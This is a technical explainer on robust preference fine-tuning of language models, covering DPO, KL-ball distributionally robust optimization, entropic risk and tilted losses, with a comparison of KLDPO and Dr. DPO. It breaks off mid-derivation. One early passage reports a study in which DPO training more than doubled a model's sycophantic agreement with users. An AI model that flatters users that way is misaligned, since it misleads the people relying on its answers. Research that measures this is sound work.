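# Risk-sensitive objectives and robust preference fine-tuning of language models

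## Preference fine-tuning and why the average can mislead

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one, and training makes responses of the better kind more likely. Robust preference fine-tuning methods are designed for cases where the comparisons may be wrong or may not represent the people who will use the model. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the one dataset it has, while some robust methods minimise the worst average loss over a set of possible datasets. Besides guarding against unreliable data, this changes how much weight training gives to bad outcomes compared with good ones, which economists and decision theorists call an attitude to risk.

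A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that point it continues its user's words instead of answering them (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Developers then train it on demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), on preferences, and often on tasks whose results a program can check. For preferences, many use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of responses labelled by preference. *WildTrace* (2026) names DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the main parts of a current recipe. Preference training can change a model in ways its developers did not intend. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which the open model OLMo-3-7B sycophantically agreed with its user more than doubled after DPO. Some developers do not use DPO. The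 recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) scores the model's own fresh responses with a separate reward model, so training does not depend on a fixed set of pairs.

### From a comparison to a loss

Learning from choices requires some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, or reward, r, and makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

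P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

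where x is a prompt, y is the model's response and π_ref is the reference model, the model as it stood before preference fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for straying from the reference model, and β sets its price. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q lies from a distribution P:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(z) · log(Q(z) / P(z))

In words, it is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of how much more likely Q makes each outcome than P does. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite if Q gives positive probability to an outcome that P rules out. Swapping Q and P generally changes the value. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a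 few high-scoring answers.

The same paper introduced DPO, which gets rid of the separate reward model. For any reward r, the model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z would be very expensive to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. What remains is the margin, with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one:

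m = β · [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))]

The probability that the model implicitly assigns to the recorded preference is σ(m), and the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(m).

In an invented example, a user asks whether to see a doctor about a mole that has changed shape. The preferred response says yes, and the rejected one reassures the user. The two responses have the following log-probabilities (natural logarithms throughout).

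| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −41 | −3 |

With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The implied probability of the recorded preference is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the annotator had ticked the wrong box, the same trained model would have a margin of −0.5, a probability of 0.38 and a loss of 0.97. The loss also depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the margin would be 5 and the loss under 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in their experiments on film reviews.

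The margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, so it is a poor guide to how likely the trained model is to give each response. If the reference model strongly favoured the rejected response, the trained model can have a large positive margin and still give that response more often than the preferred one. A low DPO loss therefore does not guarantee that the rejected response has become rare.

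### What an average leaves out

DPO minimises the mean loss over all the pairs. A pair pulls harder on the model when the model ranks it the wrong way round, because the pull is proportional to the steepness of the logistic loss, σ(−m), which is 0.38 for the pair above and 0.62 for the mislabelled version. The objective still weights every pair's loss equally. As Jian and Yang (2026) point out in *TPO*, minimising it assumes that preferences in use will follow the same distribution as preferences in training.

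Suppose we compare two models on a hundred training pairs, ten of which are about medical questions. Model A has a loss of 0.5 on every pair. Model B has a loss of 0.3 on the ninety ordinary pairs and 2.3 on the ten medical ones.

| | Loss, ordinary pairs | Loss, medical pairs | Mean in training | Mean if 30% of prompts are medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

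Standard training does not favor either model. Yet Model B assigns a probability of only 10% to the recorded preference on the medical pairs. If medical questions are three times as common among users as in the data, Model B's mean loss almost doubles, while Model A's stays the same.

An objective that weights outcomes only by their probability, as the mean does, is risk-neutral. From here on, a risk-averse objective is one that puts extra weight on high losses or low rewards, and a risk-seeking objective is one that puts extra weight on low losses or high rewards. Sign conventions differ between papers. Some write their objective in terms of the log-likelihood, log σ(m), which is the negative of the DPO loss, so a formula that emphasizes large log-likelihoods emphasizes small losses.

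Any risk-averse objective prefers Model A to Model B. Its rule for weighting losses determines how much extra average loss it accepts to reduce risk, and so whether it would still prefer a model with a loss of 0.6 on every pair to Model B. Two well-known rules are entropic risk, an exponentially weighted average, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction of outcomes.

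### Two ways for a preference dataset to be wrong

The medical example is a case of distribution shift, because the labels are sound but the data do not match how people use the model. Jian and Yang distinguish three levels of shift: in the mix of user groups, in the prompts within a group, and in the preferences that people in a group hold about the same pair of responses. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, deliberately produced the third kind. They trained the small model GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then scored it by preferences that moved gradually towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best close to its training mix and got much worse as the mix moved away.

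Label noise is a different fault, in which the label does not record what a careful annotator would prefer. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF (a widely used set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness) and 48% in SHP. These figures are probably best read as upper estimates of plain error, since a flag does not distinguish a mistake from an unusual opinion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two because users can disagree without either being mistaken. For example, one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long. Labels can also come from a model, and nearly half of OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs came from a pipeline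 with a GPT model as judge.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, tested the effect of such errors by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. With 10% and 30% of the pairs swapped, DPO improved more slowly over the same amount of training. With 40% swapped, the final model was clearly worse, and lowering β did not make up the difference. Real errors may do more harm than random swaps, because they can push the training signal towards permissiveness instead of weakening it evenly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which looks like pure noise. But on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than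 the more consistent half did, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Shift and noise call for opposite treatment, but they cannot be told apart by the loss alone. Model B's ten pairs with a loss of 2.3 are an example. If they represent a group of users who are underrepresented in the data, training should give them more weight. But if all ten labels are wrong, Model B gives each wrong label a probability of 10% and the right one 90%, so its loss against the right label would be about 0.1. The high recorded loss is then a sign that the model has learned the correct preference, and extra weight on those pairs would undo that learning.

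Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish shift from contamination by when each occurs. Shift happens after the developer has chosen a model, so the cautious approach is pessimistic and prepares for the worst distribution that might follow. Contamination happens before, so the developer can try to undo it with an optimistic approach, looking among the possible clean datasets for one that the model fits well. Some DPO variants address only noise, such as the loss in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), though Xu and colleagues note that this loss assumes the developer knows what share of the labels is wrong. A dataset can have both problems at once. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, address both and warn that many methods built for shift give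 extra weight to extreme data points, and so can amplify the damage from outliers.

### Minimising against the worst distribution in a set

The pessimistic approach has a general name, distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the field and trace it to a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should buy when the distribution of demand is only partly known. The developer names a set of distributions that might turn out to be the true one and picks the model parameters θ whose expected loss is smallest under the worst member of the set:

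minimise over θ: max over Q in the set of E_Q[loss(θ)]

Everything then hangs on the set. A common choice is the KL ball, which holds every distribution within a fixed divergence ρ of the training data P:

{ Q : KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ }

When P is a finite dataset, each Q in the ball is a new set of weights on the same examples. In the medical case, P puts 0.9 on ordinary pairs and 0.1 on medical ones. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.7 · log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154. With ρ set to that figure, this mix is the worst distribution in the ball for Model B, with a mean loss of 0.9. Reweighting doesn't change Model A's mean loss, so its worst case is 0.5 and it is the better model under the robust objective. At ρ = log 10, about 2.3, the ball includes the distribution with only medical pairs, and Model B's worst case reaches 2.3. The radius therefore limits how much weight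 the rare and badly handled pairs can gain.

The KL divergence is infinite for any Q that includes a kind of example missing from P, so no KL ball of finite radius contains such a Q. If the dataset has no medical pairs, KL robustness therefore gives no protection on medical questions, however large ρ is. The worst-case distribution in the ball with ρ = 0.154 also triples the weight of the ten medical pairs even if their labels are wrong.

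KL divergence has two roles in this literature that are easy to confuse. In RLHF, it measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses is from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. In the KL ball, it measures how far one weighting of the training examples is from another, and ρ is the largest difference allowed. Xu and colleagues' robust version of DPO uses both, since it takes the DPO loss, which includes β, and minimises its worst expected value over a KL ball around the data.

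A developer who adopts a KL ball is worried about the data. In their survey, Kuhn and colleagues connect this worry with ambiguity aversion, the dislike of not knowing the odds. Many people, for example, would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix. Risk aversion is a dislike of bad outcomes even when the odds are known. The two are mathematically linked because, for a large class of risk measures, scoring outcomes with the measure gives the same number as taking the worst average over some set of distributions. Guarding against doubt about the dataset therefore has the same effect in training as being averse to high losses within it. But a high loss on a preference pair can come from a neglected group, a wrong label or a harmful response, so it is unclear which of these the model becomes averse to.

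## From a KL ball to an exponential average of losses

Kuhn and colleagues call the inner search for the worst distribution "nature's subproblem". For a KL ball, it reduces to choosing one number, the temperature, and computing an exponentially weighted average of the losses. This simplification is useful because every update to the model changes the losses, which may change the worst-case weighting of the data.

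For example, in an invented dataset of ten preference pairs, the model has a DPO loss of 0.2 on nine pairs and 2.0 on the tenth, so it assigns the recorded preference a probability of 82% on each of the nine and 14% on the tenth. The mean loss is 0.38.

### Putting a price on divergence

The derivation is simpler if divergence has a price instead of a limit. Let P be the original weighting, with 0.1 on each pair, and let Q be any other weighting. Then look for the Q that gives the highest mean loss after a charge of τ per unit of KL divergence:

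maximise over Q: E_Q[L] − τ · KL(Q ‖ P)

With τ = 1, moving weight onto the tenth pair (and sharing the rest equally among the other nine) has the following effect.

| Weight on the tenth pair | Mean loss under Q | KL divergence from P | Mean loss minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

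The best weight is about 0.40, because adding weight raises the mean loss more than it raises the penalty up to that point, and less beyond it.

There is a formula for both the maximum and the Q that reaches it. Define a new weighting Q*, which multiplies each pair's original weight by exp(L/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one:

Q*(z) = P(z) · exp(L(z)/τ) / Z, with Z = E_P[exp(L/τ)]

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the loss on each pair:

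L(z) = τ log Z + τ log(Q*(z) / P(z))

Now average both sides under an arbitrary Q and subtract τ · KL(Q ‖ P). The terms in P cancel, which leaves

E_Q[L] − τ · KL(Q ‖ P) = τ log Z − τ · KL(Q ‖ Q*)

Only the last term depends on Q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the left side is largest when Q = Q*. Its maximum is

τ · log E_P[exp(L/τ)]

In the example, Z is 0.9 · exp(0.2) + 0.1 · exp(2), or 1.838. Its logarithm is 0.61, and the tenth pair's weight is 0.1 · exp(2) / 1.838, or 0.40.

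This result is called the Donsker-Varadhan formula or the Gibbs variational principle. Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, trace it to papers that Donsker and Varadhan published between 1975 and 1983. DPO's closed form for the trained model is also an exponential tilt, but it reweights responses to a prompt instead of training pairs, and it has the reward in place of the loss and β in place of τ.

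The maximum, τ log E_P[exp(L/τ)], is the entropic risk of the loss at temperature τ. Actuaries call this formula the exponential premium principle (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, 2017, *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*). In finance, it is a convex risk measure, a concept that Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, credit to three independent sources: Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin; Heath; and Föllmer and Schied. A convex risk measure is typically the largest value, over a class of distributions, of the expected loss minus a penalty that is larger for less plausible distributions. For entropic risk, the penalty is τ times the KL divergence.

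### What the temperature controls

Lowering the temperature makes divergence cheaper, so more weight moves to the tenth pair.

| Temperature τ | Entropic risk | Weight on the tenth pair | Mean loss under the tilt | KL divergence of the tilt from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.64 | 1.37 |

As τ goes to infinity, each weight approaches 0.1 and entropic risk falls toward the mean loss, 0.38. As τ approaches zero, the tenth pair's weight approaches 1 and entropic risk approaches the largest loss, 2.0. For small τ, entropic risk is close to 2 − τ · log 10, or 1.77 at τ = 0.1.

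If one pair's loss exceeds another's by d, tilting multiplies the ratio of their weights by exp(d/τ). The gap in the example is 1.8, so at τ = 1 the tenth pair gets about six times the weight of each of the other pairs. Tilting depends only on the differences between losses, so adding a constant to every loss would leave the weights unchanged.

Training uses the same weights, because the gradient of entropic risk with respect to the model's parameters is the average of the pairs' gradients under Q*. A training step at τ = 1 therefore gives the tenth pair's gradient a weight of 0.40, where ordinary DPO would give it 0.10. Nothing else in the update changes, and training needs no separate search for the worst weighting.

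An optimistic version reverses the signs. It looks for the weighting with the lowest mean loss and adds the charge for divergence:

minimum over Q of E_Q[L] + τ · KL(Q ‖ P) = −τ · log E_P[exp(−L/τ)]

In the optimistic version, the optimal weights are proportional to P(z) · exp(−L(z)/τ). At τ = 1 the value is 0.29, below the mean, and the tenth pair's weight drops from 0.10 to 0.02. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) derives both versions from one formula and labels the pessimistic one risk-averse and the optimistic one risk-seeking. If the tenth label is wrong, the optimistic version is more useful because it gives that pair little weight.

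The symbol λ is easy to misread because its meaning varies across this literature. Bhole and colleagues use it for a signed inverse temperature, which is negative in the risk-averse case. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, uses it for the temperature itself. Doubling λ therefore reduces risk aversion in Melo's formula but increases it in Bhole and colleagues' when λ is negative.

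### From the price back to the ball

A KL ball sets a limit on divergence, ρ, and charges nothing for using it. The penalised result still gives a bound on the worst case. For any Q in the ball and any positive τ,

E_Q[L] ≤ τ · KL(Q ‖ P) + τ · log E_P[exp(L/τ)] ≤ τρ + τ · log E_P[exp(L/τ)]

The first inequality holds because entropic risk is the maximum of the penalised objective, and the second because the divergence is at most ρ. Every temperature therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the best temperature gives the lowest. With ρ = 0.315, the example has these bounds:

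- at τ = 0.5, 0.16 + 0.96 = 1.12
- at τ = 1, 0.315 + 0.61 = 0.92
- at τ = 2, 0.63 + 0.47 = 1.10

The bound at τ = 1 is exact. The tilted distribution at that temperature lies on the edge of the ball, with a divergence of 0.315, and its mean loss of 0.92 equals the upper bound. No other distribution in the ball can therefore have a higher mean loss.

The same argument works for other radii. As τ falls, the tilt moves steadily further from P, so some temperature puts it exactly on the edge of the ball. The exception is a ball large enough to contain the distribution with all its weight on the worst outcome. The worst case is then simply the largest loss, and the best temperature falls to zero. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that this happens once ρ reaches log(1/κ), where κ is the probability of the worst outcome under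 P. Since κ is 0.1 in the example, the threshold is log 10, or about 2.3. In general, then,

worst expected loss in the ball = infimum over τ > 0 of { τρ + τ · log E_P[exp(L/τ)] }

The quantity on the right is the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR). Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in 2011 and arrived at it from a different direction, through a bound on the probability of large losses. Chernoff's inequality states that the probability of a loss of at least a is no more than exp(−a/τ) · E_P[exp(L/τ)]. Setting that bound equal to a chosen tail fraction α and solving for a gives

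a = τ · log(1/α) + τ · log E_P[exp(L/τ)]

Minimising over τ gives the formula for the ball, with ρ = log(1/α). The abstract of *Entropic Value-at-Risk* describes EVaR as the tightest bound of this kind on CVaR and on value-at-risk, the loss that a share α of outcomes exceeds. The relation between ρ and α also lets us read a radius as a tail fraction. By Hu and Hong's figures, a radius of about 3.0 corresponds to a tail of 5%, and a radius of 0.5 to 61%, more than half of all outcomes. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (Pichler and Schlotter, 2018) instead uses α for the confidence level, which is one minus the tail fraction, so the radius there is log(1/(1 − α)).

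Hu and Hong proved the duality for discrete and continuous losses, including many unbounded ones. They note that earlier studies of such balls had mostly assumed a finite set of possible values. Their proof also makes the robust problem practical, because a developer can minimise over the model and the temperature together instead of solving one optimisation inside another. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the combined problem is convex too. A language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, so training may still stop at a poor solution. The duality still holds in that case, because it applies separately to each fixed set of parameters.

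### Small balls penalise the spread of losses

When the radius is small, the formula simplifies to the mean plus a charge for spread. As Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler note, log E_P[exp(tL)] is the cumulant-generating function of the loss. Its expansion in powers of t begins with the mean and the variance. Setting t = 1/τ and multiplying by τ gives

entropic risk = mean + Var/(2τ) + (terms in 1/τ² and beyond)

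The next term depends on skewness, and it is positive when the long tail is on the side of high losses. Ignoring it and adding τρ leaves an expression in τ that is easy to minimise. The best temperature and the worst case are approximately

τ ≈ √(Var/(2ρ)) and worst case ≈ mean + √(2ρ · Var)

The losses in the example have a variance of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.54. At ρ = 0.007, the approximation gives a worst case of 0.444 (the exact value is 0.447) and a temperature of 4.6 (the exact value is 5). At ρ = 0.315, it gives a worst case of 0.81 (the exact value is 0.92) and a temperature of 0.68 (the exact value is 1). All four estimates are too low because the losses are skewed towards high values. Hu and Hong show that the approximation is exact at every radius if the losses are normally distributed. The worst distribution in the ball is then another normal distribution with the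 same variance and a higher mean.

To leading order, then, a small KL ball adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average loss, while a high fixed temperature adds a multiple of the variance. Neither term is specific to bad outcomes, because a loss below the mean raises the variance as much as one equally far above it. The focus on bad outcomes comes from the higher-order terms, which matter more as the radius grows or the temperature falls.

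Because the amount added to the mean loss grows with the square root of the radius, the first small increases in radius add more than later increases of the same size. In the example, the approximation adds 0.08 at a radius of 0.01, and the radius must reach 0.04 to double that.

### Why a fixed radius is not a fixed temperature

Each radius has a matching temperature that depends on the current losses. If training halves every loss in the example, to 0.1 on nine pairs and 1.0 on the tenth, the fixed-radius and fixed-temperature objectives no longer give the pairs the same weights, as they did before.

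| | Weight on the tenth pair | Temperature | Radius | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, either objective | 0.40 | 1 | 0.315 | 0.92 (ball) or 0.61 (entropic risk) |
| After, radius fixed | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.46 |
| After, temperature fixed | 0.21 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.24 |

With a fixed radius, the tenth pair keeps its weight of 0.40 as long as its loss is the highest and the others are equal, however small the gap. If the temperature is fixed instead, the weights even out as the losses converge, and training moves back towards minimizing the ordinary mean.

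The difference can be more serious when the gap widens. Suppose the tenth label is wrong, and the model's loss on that pair rises as it learns the correct preference, widening the gap from 1.8 to 3.6. With the radius fixed at 0.315, the pair's weight stays at 0.40. At a fixed temperature of 1, it rises from 0.40 to 0.80, so one wrong label accounts for most of the gradient.

Jaiswal and colleagues express the dependence in the other direction. For a fixed temperature τ, entropic risk is the maximum over all radii ρ of the ball's worst case minus τρ. The maximizing radius depends on the decision being evaluated, which in preference fine-tuning is the current model. In the original example, that radius is 0.315, and the entropic risk is 0.92 − 0.315 ≈ 0.61.

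Economists would call the matching temperature the shadow price of the radius, the rate at which the worst case rises as the radius grows. Melo stresses that the two formulations agree only when the temperature equals this shadow price. When ρ is zero, the ball contains only P, the best temperature is infinite, and the result is the ordinary mean, not entropic risk, even though the term τρ disappears.

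The two objectives can still lead to the same model. If a developer minimises over the model and the temperature together and finds the best pair, that model also minimises entropic risk at that temperature. However, the developer only learns this temperature by solving the optimisation. Bhole and colleagues describe risk-sensitive control as a "soft" form of distributional robustness in which the designer sets the multiplier beforehand instead of solving for it. This is reasonable, but it changes the guarantee. If a method starts from a KL ball, as Xu and colleagues' KLDPO does, and a developer then holds the temperature constant for convenience, the final model is no longer the best one for the ball's original radius.

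Unlike the radius, the temperature also has units of loss. If every loss is multiplied by ten, the same radius gives the same worst distribution in the ball, but the temperature must be ten times higher to give that distribution. DPO losses depend strongly on β, so a temperature that works at β = 0.1 may be far too high or too low at β = 1. Choosing a radius is not easy either. Hu and Hong list the lack of practical guidance on its size among the limitations of KL balls, at least for continuous distributions.

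### Infinite risk and missing outcomes

All of this assumes that the average of exp(L/τ) is finite. It always is for a finite dataset with finite losses, but it may not be for the population the data come from. Hu and Hong say that the loss has a light right tail if the average is finite for at least one temperature τ. They prove that without a light right tail, the worst case over a KL ball of any positive radius is infinite.

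When the loss has a heavy enough tail, its mean has no upper limit within a KL ball, because the divergence needed to make a rare event common grows only logarithmically with the event's rarity. Moving a weight ε onto an event of probability p requires a divergence of at most about ε · log(1/p). Suppose the loss exceeds x with probability 1/x², and the ball allows a divergence of 0.1. The loss exceeds 1,000 with a probability of one in a million, and a divergence of 0.1 is enough to raise that probability to 0.7%, which adds about 7 to the mean loss. The same divergence can instead raise the probability of a loss above a million to 0.36%, which adds about 3,600. If the probability of exceeding x is exp(−x) instead, the divergence needed per unit of weight grows as fast as the loss, so moving weight onto a rare event adds only about 0.1 to the mean, however far out the event lies. Several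 other measures of distance have the same problem as KL, including total variation and the Hellinger distance.

A fixed temperature places a stricter condition on the loss distribution than a ball does, because the average has to be finite at that temperature. For the exponential distribution just described, Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler's formula for the average gives a finite entropic risk only if τ is greater than 1. EVaR is finite for every radius, because it minimises over all temperatures, including those above 1. In DPO, exp(L) equals 1 + exp(−m), where m is the margin, so entropic risk at τ = 1 is finite only if very negative margins are exponentially rare.

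Tilting multiplies each original weight by a positive number, so it cannot add outcomes missing from the data, and at a positive temperature it never removes a pair. Even at τ = 0.5, each of the nine easy pairs keeps a weight of about 0.02. Hu and Hong contrast this with other robust methods, whose worst-case distributions often concentrate on a few points.

A finite sample can miss outcomes that exist in the population. Suppose one preference pair in ten has a loss of 2.0 in the population and the rest have a loss of 0.2. A random sample of ten pairs has a 35% chance of containing only pairs with a loss of 0.2. Entropic risk and EVaR computed on that sample would both be 0.2, at every temperature and every radius, because there would be no high-loss pair to reweight.

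Even one high-loss example can greatly change entropic risk. If we add to the original data a kind of pair that has a loss of 20 and occurs once in a million pairs, the mean loss rises by only 0.00002, but entropic risk at τ = 1 rises from 0.61 to 6.2. If the dataset happens to contain no such pair, the entropic risk computed from it stays at 0.61.

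## Two robust DPO losses with opposite attitudes to risk

Wu and colleagues presented Dr. DPO (short for distributionally robustifying DPO) at ICLR 2025, and Xu and colleagues presented KLDPO at NeurIPS 2025. Both groups describe their variant of DPO as distributionally robust, and both variants use the duality between KL balls and exponential averages. KLDPO is risk-averse because it gives extra weight to the pairs the model ranks worst. Dr. DPO gives those pairs less weight, which makes it risk-seeking.

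### One formula, two signs

Each method looks in a KL ball around the dataset for the distribution that maximises an average. KLDPO maximises the average DPO loss, L = −log σ(m), where m is the margin. Dr. DPO maximises the average log-likelihood, log σ(m), which is −L. A distribution with a high average log-likelihood has a low average loss, so Dr. DPO ends up with the most favourable distribution in the ball. With the temperature fixed, the two losses are

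KLDPO: τ · log E[exp(L/τ)]

Dr. DPO: −β′ · log E[exp(−L/β′)]

Here β′ is Wu and colleagues' symbol for the temperature and is unrelated to DPO's β. These are the pessimistic and optimistic formulas from the previous section.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with two preference pairs, one labelled correctly and one with its label flipped. Their log-likelihoods are −0.1 and −1.0, so the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 90% on the correct pair and 37% on the flipped one. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap of 0.9 between the log-likelihoods changes the ratio of the weights by a factor of exp(9), or about 8,100.

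| | Loss | Weight in DPO | Weight in Dr. DPO | Weight in KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Flipped label | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Weighted mean loss | | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Dr. DPO learns almost entirely from the correct label and KLDPO almost entirely from the wrong one. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe Dr. DPO's weights as a worst-case distribution. They point out that the weights raise the total log-likelihood from −1.1 to −0.2, which is an improvement. The confusion probably comes from the word "maximise". In their appendix, they say that robust optimization traditionally maximises a loss but the criterion varies between applications. They use the same reading to argue that DPO itself is a form of robust optimization. But if higher values of the criterion are better, maximising it gives the best case.

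The sign also affects the paper's main guarantee. Wu and colleagues present a theorem that the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under an ideal, correctly labelled distribution. The inequality in their proof bounds the log-likelihood from above and therefore the loss from below, so it does not limit how high the loss can get. The proof also omits the term for the ball's radius. Without that term, the inequality fails in their own example, where the upper bound is −0.169 but the average log-likelihood under the new weights is −0.100.

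This is a problem with the description more than with the method. An optimistic search makes sense if some of the labels are wrong, as Blanchet and colleagues' distinction between shift and contamination implies. But a developer who picks Dr. DPO for the worst-case protection the paper promises would get the opposite. Wu and colleagues also call a β′ of 0.5 conservative and a β′ of 2 risk-tolerant, because the smaller value reduces the influence of doubtful pairs. In terms of attitude to losses, though, the smaller value is more risk-seeking, and Dr. DPO approaches ordinary, risk-neutral DPO as β′ grows.

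### A family that contains both

Machine learning already had a name for this family when the two methods appeared. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed replacing the average loss with

(1/t) · log E[exp(t · L)]

where t can be any real number other than zero. Positive values of t give entropic risk at temperature 1/t, and KLDPO is the case t = 1/τ. Negative values give the optimistic version, which approaches the smallest loss in the data as t goes to minus infinity, and Dr. DPO is the case t = −1/β′.

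A longer version of the work, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021), shows how t affects the estimated centre of a cloud of points with a few outliers. The ordinary average loss gives the mean, which the outliers pull away from the cloud. A suitable negative t gives an estimate close to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and the outliers affect it much less. A positive t moves the estimate towards the outliers, which is useful if they are real cases that the model has to handle.

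The sign of t also affects how hard the loss is to train. If each example's loss is strongly convex, the tilted loss is too for every positive t, while Li, Beirami and colleagues need a separate assumption for negative t. But when t is large and positive, the objective's maximum curvature grows in proportion to t, so training generally needs smaller steps.

Negative tilts have the advantage when losses are extreme. In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024) prove that for negative t, the gap between the tilted loss on a sample and the true expected loss shrinks as the sample grows. This holds even for unbounded losses, provided that E[L^(1+ε)] is bounded for some ε between 0 and 1. The rate is n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is n^(−1/2) when the second moment is bounded. Many loss distributions that meet the moment condition on E[L^(1+ε)] have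 tails so heavy that the worst-case expected loss over any KL ball is infinite.

Papers in this literature also use "robust" in different senses. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) associates positive t with fairness, because it protects the worst-served examples, and negative t with robustness, because it suppresses corrupt ones. By that usage, KLDPO would be a fairness method. Readers therefore need to check the formula to determine which sign a "robust" loss has.

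### What the losses become at temperature 1

Both losses become much simpler at a temperature of 1, which is Wu and colleagues' default and one of the settings Xu and colleagues tried. For the DPO loss, exp(L) is 1 + exp(−m) and exp(−L) is σ(m), which gives

KLDPO at τ = 1: log(1 + E[exp(−m)])

Dr. DPO at β′ = 1: −log E[σ(m)]

Minimising the KLDPO expression is the same as minimising the average of exp(−m), the exponential loss used in boosting. Boosting builds a classifier in stages, and each stage gives more weight to the examples the classifier still gets wrong. Minimising the Dr. DPO expression is the same as maximising the average of σ(m), the mean probability that the model gives to the recorded preferences. Each pair's term in that average lies between 0 and 1.

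The table shows how strongly one pair affects its own margin under each loss, omitting a factor shared by every pair in a batch.

| Margin | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (model disagrees with the label) | 0.95 | 20 | 0.045 |
| 0 (model is undecided) | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 (model agrees with the label) | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.045 |

In DPO the pull never exceeds 1, while in KLDPO it grows exponentially as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. In Dr. DPO the pull is strongest when the model is undecided and fades as the model becomes more confident in either direction, so training has little effect on a pair that the model confidently ranks opposite to its label. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so under Dr. DPO every pair starts with the strongest pull.

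Dr. DPO at this temperature has a property that explains much of its resistance to noise. Suppose a random process flips each label with probability ε, regardless of what the pair contains. A flip turns m into −m, and σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), so the expected objective is

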